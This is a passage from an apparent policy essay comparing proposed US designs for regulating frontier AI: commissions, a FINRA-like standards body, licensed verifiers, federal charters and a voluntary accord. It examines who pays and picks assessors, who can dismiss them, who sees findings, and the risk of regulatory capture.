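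But such a valuable certificate gives companies a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Overseers would need to notice a lax one before its clients caused harm, because afterwards the victims might have nobody to sue. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because it protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over disasters caused by models they assessed. Few small evaluators could survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster, so this protection may be necessary to get anyone to do the job, but it also removes a reason to be careful.

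### New regulators

Some proposals would have a new public body do more of the work. The Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, wants a five-member AI Regulatory Commission (Sunstein 2026, *The AI Regulatory Commission*). He says it should be able to make rules, investigate, demand reports, fine companies and issue emergency orders, but he is unsure whether it should license companies or collect fees from them. He thinks several members would deliberate better than one head, and would like them to be independent to reduce political pressure.

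Sunstein doubts that Congress can still make such a commission independent after *Slaughter*. He suggests that the president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause. This is the kind of promise Kydland and Prescott thought governments would be tempted to break, because a president is most likely to want to dismiss a member just when the promise matters. Breaking a public promise might still hurt the president, though.

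In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. Independent technical experts would review each frontier model up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis wants the industry to pay because the computers and staff needed for testing are expensive.

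The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a similar plan, Eastland and Cook reported the same week. Officials hoped it would please both banks that feared cyberattacks and AI companies that had complained about sudden and inconsistent restrictions. Both industries would help set the standards. The White House has not adopted the plan, and Bessent's version may have changed since. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes a body that would report to a Treasury official, whereas the July plan had it reporting to the SEC.

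Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects that all of these plans ultimately rely on an official whom the president can dismiss. He prefers an independent board to write standards and private auditors to check that companies meet them, as in accounting. In 2001 the international accounting board separated from the profession that had run it. Its members became full-time and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Regulators later gained a veto over appointments to the board but not over its decisions. The analogy is more useful for writing standards than for checking compliance, because companies still pay their own accounting auditors.

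The strictest proposal is the National AI Charter Act, which Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington State, released as an outline on 1 October. It would treat AI companies rather like national banks. Congress would have to approve a charter for any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve charters for smaller companies. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and safety inspectors could order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal argues that a company wanting to build AI should first accept public terms. She also wants to separate AI developers from the companies that own chips and data centres, so that the owners cannot control the developers. The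 outline does not yet define an AI company.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the assessor | Who can dismiss its heads | Who sees the findings | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal commission (Sunstein) | Undecided, perhaps AI companies | The commission | The president, probably | Undecided; its first report might have public and secret versions | The commission, in an emergency |
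| FINRA-like body (Hassabis) | AI companies | The body itself | Undecided; the SEC can remove FINRA's officers | Undecided | Nobody at first; later, no release without a review |
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | The developer | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The verifier's owners; Commerce can revoke its licence | Commerce and the developer; the public sees an edited copy | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
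| Federal charters (Jayapal) | AI companies, through charter fees | The federal authority | Undecided, probably the president | Undecided | The federal government |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer can replace the auditor | The developer's board | The developer |

California's verifiers and Ball's certifiers are closest to the FRONTIER Act, except that developers can decline to use them.

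The evidence on drug fees, credit ratings and Gujarat's pollution audits suggests that who chooses the assessor matters at least as much as who pays it. By that standard, the accord is the weakest design. The FRONTIER Act is only partly better, because the largest developers would still choose and pay their own verifiers.

The Act relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. Suppose a client is worth $50 million to a verifier over five years, and a harsh report carries a 30% risk that the client will switch to a rival. A harsh report then costs the verifier $15 million on average. If the verifier has four clients, losing its licence would cost it $200 million, so a soft report would cost it more on average only if the government has more than a 7.5% chance of catching it and revoking the licence. If the verifier has just one client, that chance must be more than 30%.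 Probably no more than a dozen companies are big enough to need a verifier under the Act, so many verifiers could have only one or two clients.

The government could repeat some assessments at random to check them, as the Gujarat reformers did. The Act lets officials order repeats but does not require them. The government could also assign verifiers and pay them from fees collected from all the largest developers. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Verifiers would need to stay with one company for more than a few months, because its internal systems take time to learn.

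A FINRA-like body would avoid this competition for clients, but a few big companies would provide most of its money. None of FINRA's thousands of member firms could cripple it by withholding fees, but if six AI companies shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget. A law making the fees compulsory would remove most of that threat. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and recommends that industry money pay only for shared testing equipment, and that neutral money pay for writing the standards. FINRA's record is mixed and does not settle whether the model would work for AI.

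**Dismissal.** Private verifiers are harder for a president to control than a commission, since the government cannot dismiss their staff, but it can control who gets a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act that power would belong to an under secretary of commerce, whom the commerce secretary appoints. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client. An administration that disliked the scheme could therefore delay that duty by licensing nobody.

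Officials could also revoke licences selectively. The Act lists the grounds for revocation, which include losing independence from the AI industry but do not include belonging to an unpopular movement. It also provides for expert panels to advise on licensing. A verifier could cite these limits in court. But the health secretary's dismissal of the vaccine committee shows how an official can cite conflicts of interest to remove unwelcome experts.

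Public reports inform the public and help to keep assessors honest. The evidence of favours to likely future employers was strongest for patent examiners, whose decisions few outsiders notice. An evaluator whose report goes only to a company's board is in a similar position. Under the FRONTIER Act the government and the company see the full report, and officials can challenge what the company removes from the public copy.

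Publication is riskier for AI than for drugs or brokers, because it may help attackers. The Council on Foreign Relations article also warns that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be among the most attractive targets in the world for spies. But secrecy can go too far, because outsiders cannot check whether a company follows rules they cannot read. In August the companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of new models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish even the framework.

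**Stopping a release.** Early approval is easier to defend when a regulator can withdraw the product to prevent further harm. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, so a regulator could allow its release while testing continues. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. The case for checking a model before release is therefore much stronger when its weights will be published. None of the designs in the table clearly distinguishes between these two cases for all models, though the FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a possible reason for a new risk assessment.

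A check before release is harder to do well in a short time. The FDA usually has ten months to review an ordinary new drug, but Hassabis proposes a limit of 30 days for checking an AI model. If a good evaluation takes 20 business days, or four weeks, the testers would have only two days left to write up and debate the results, which could cause a last-minute rush like the one at the FDA. The FRONTIER Act avoids a fixed review period because it does not require a verifier to approve each model. A company could therefore release a dangerous model between reports, although a verifier that learned of a new problem would have to report it within seven days.

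All the designs need people who can test frontier models, and many of these people have worked for the companies that build them. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the whole industry, which may leave too few people able to do the testing. A narrower rule could bar an evaluator from assessing a company it also works for or sells to. This would cover Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic without excluding everyone who once worked at an AI lab. The studies of FDA advisers offer some support for such a rule.

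### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that the leading companies want it because it would keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties.

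The Civil Aeronautics Board's treatment of new airlines is a precedent for Sacks's worry. Compliance costs also fall more heavily on small companies. If a licence costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of a developer's $10 billion budget but 20% of a start-up's $100 million budget. Even a fair regulator may trust a familiar applicant more than an unknown one, as Carpenter showed for drugs. When Hassabis published his plan, the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised it, although OpenAI and SpaceX are bitter rivals. Their shared support is suspicious under Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit.

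The designs differ greatly in how much they expose newcomers to this danger. Jayapal's would be the riskiest. A start-up that investors valued at $1 billion would need Congress to vote for its charter, and established companies could lobby against it, as truckers once lobbied to keep out new hauliers. Her plan would also break up some of the largest companies, so they would have strong reason to oppose the plan.

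The FRONTIER Act puts its most expensive duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI, and officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects start-ups from creeping regulation. But if training becomes more efficient, a small company might one day build a dangerous model with less computing power than the Act covers, and only Congress could extend the Act to cover it.

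The industry is also divided. Technology trade associations opposed California's SB 813, even though it is voluntary, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Freedman reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards supporting independent verification. The leading developers may want an auditor's approval to reassure customers, while smaller trade association members fear the bill.

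Anthropic's proposals are a better test of Sacks's accusation than its speeches. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety campaigners complained that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

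A company trying to shut out rivals would be unlikely to propose such light rules. The draft fits better with the worry that companies will support regulation to keep it weak, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Their test would still require proof that Anthropic's lobbying had moved the law away from the public interest, and Congress has not passed the bill. Anthropic may also sincerely think that the government should have to convince a judge, after its own models were taken offline in June.
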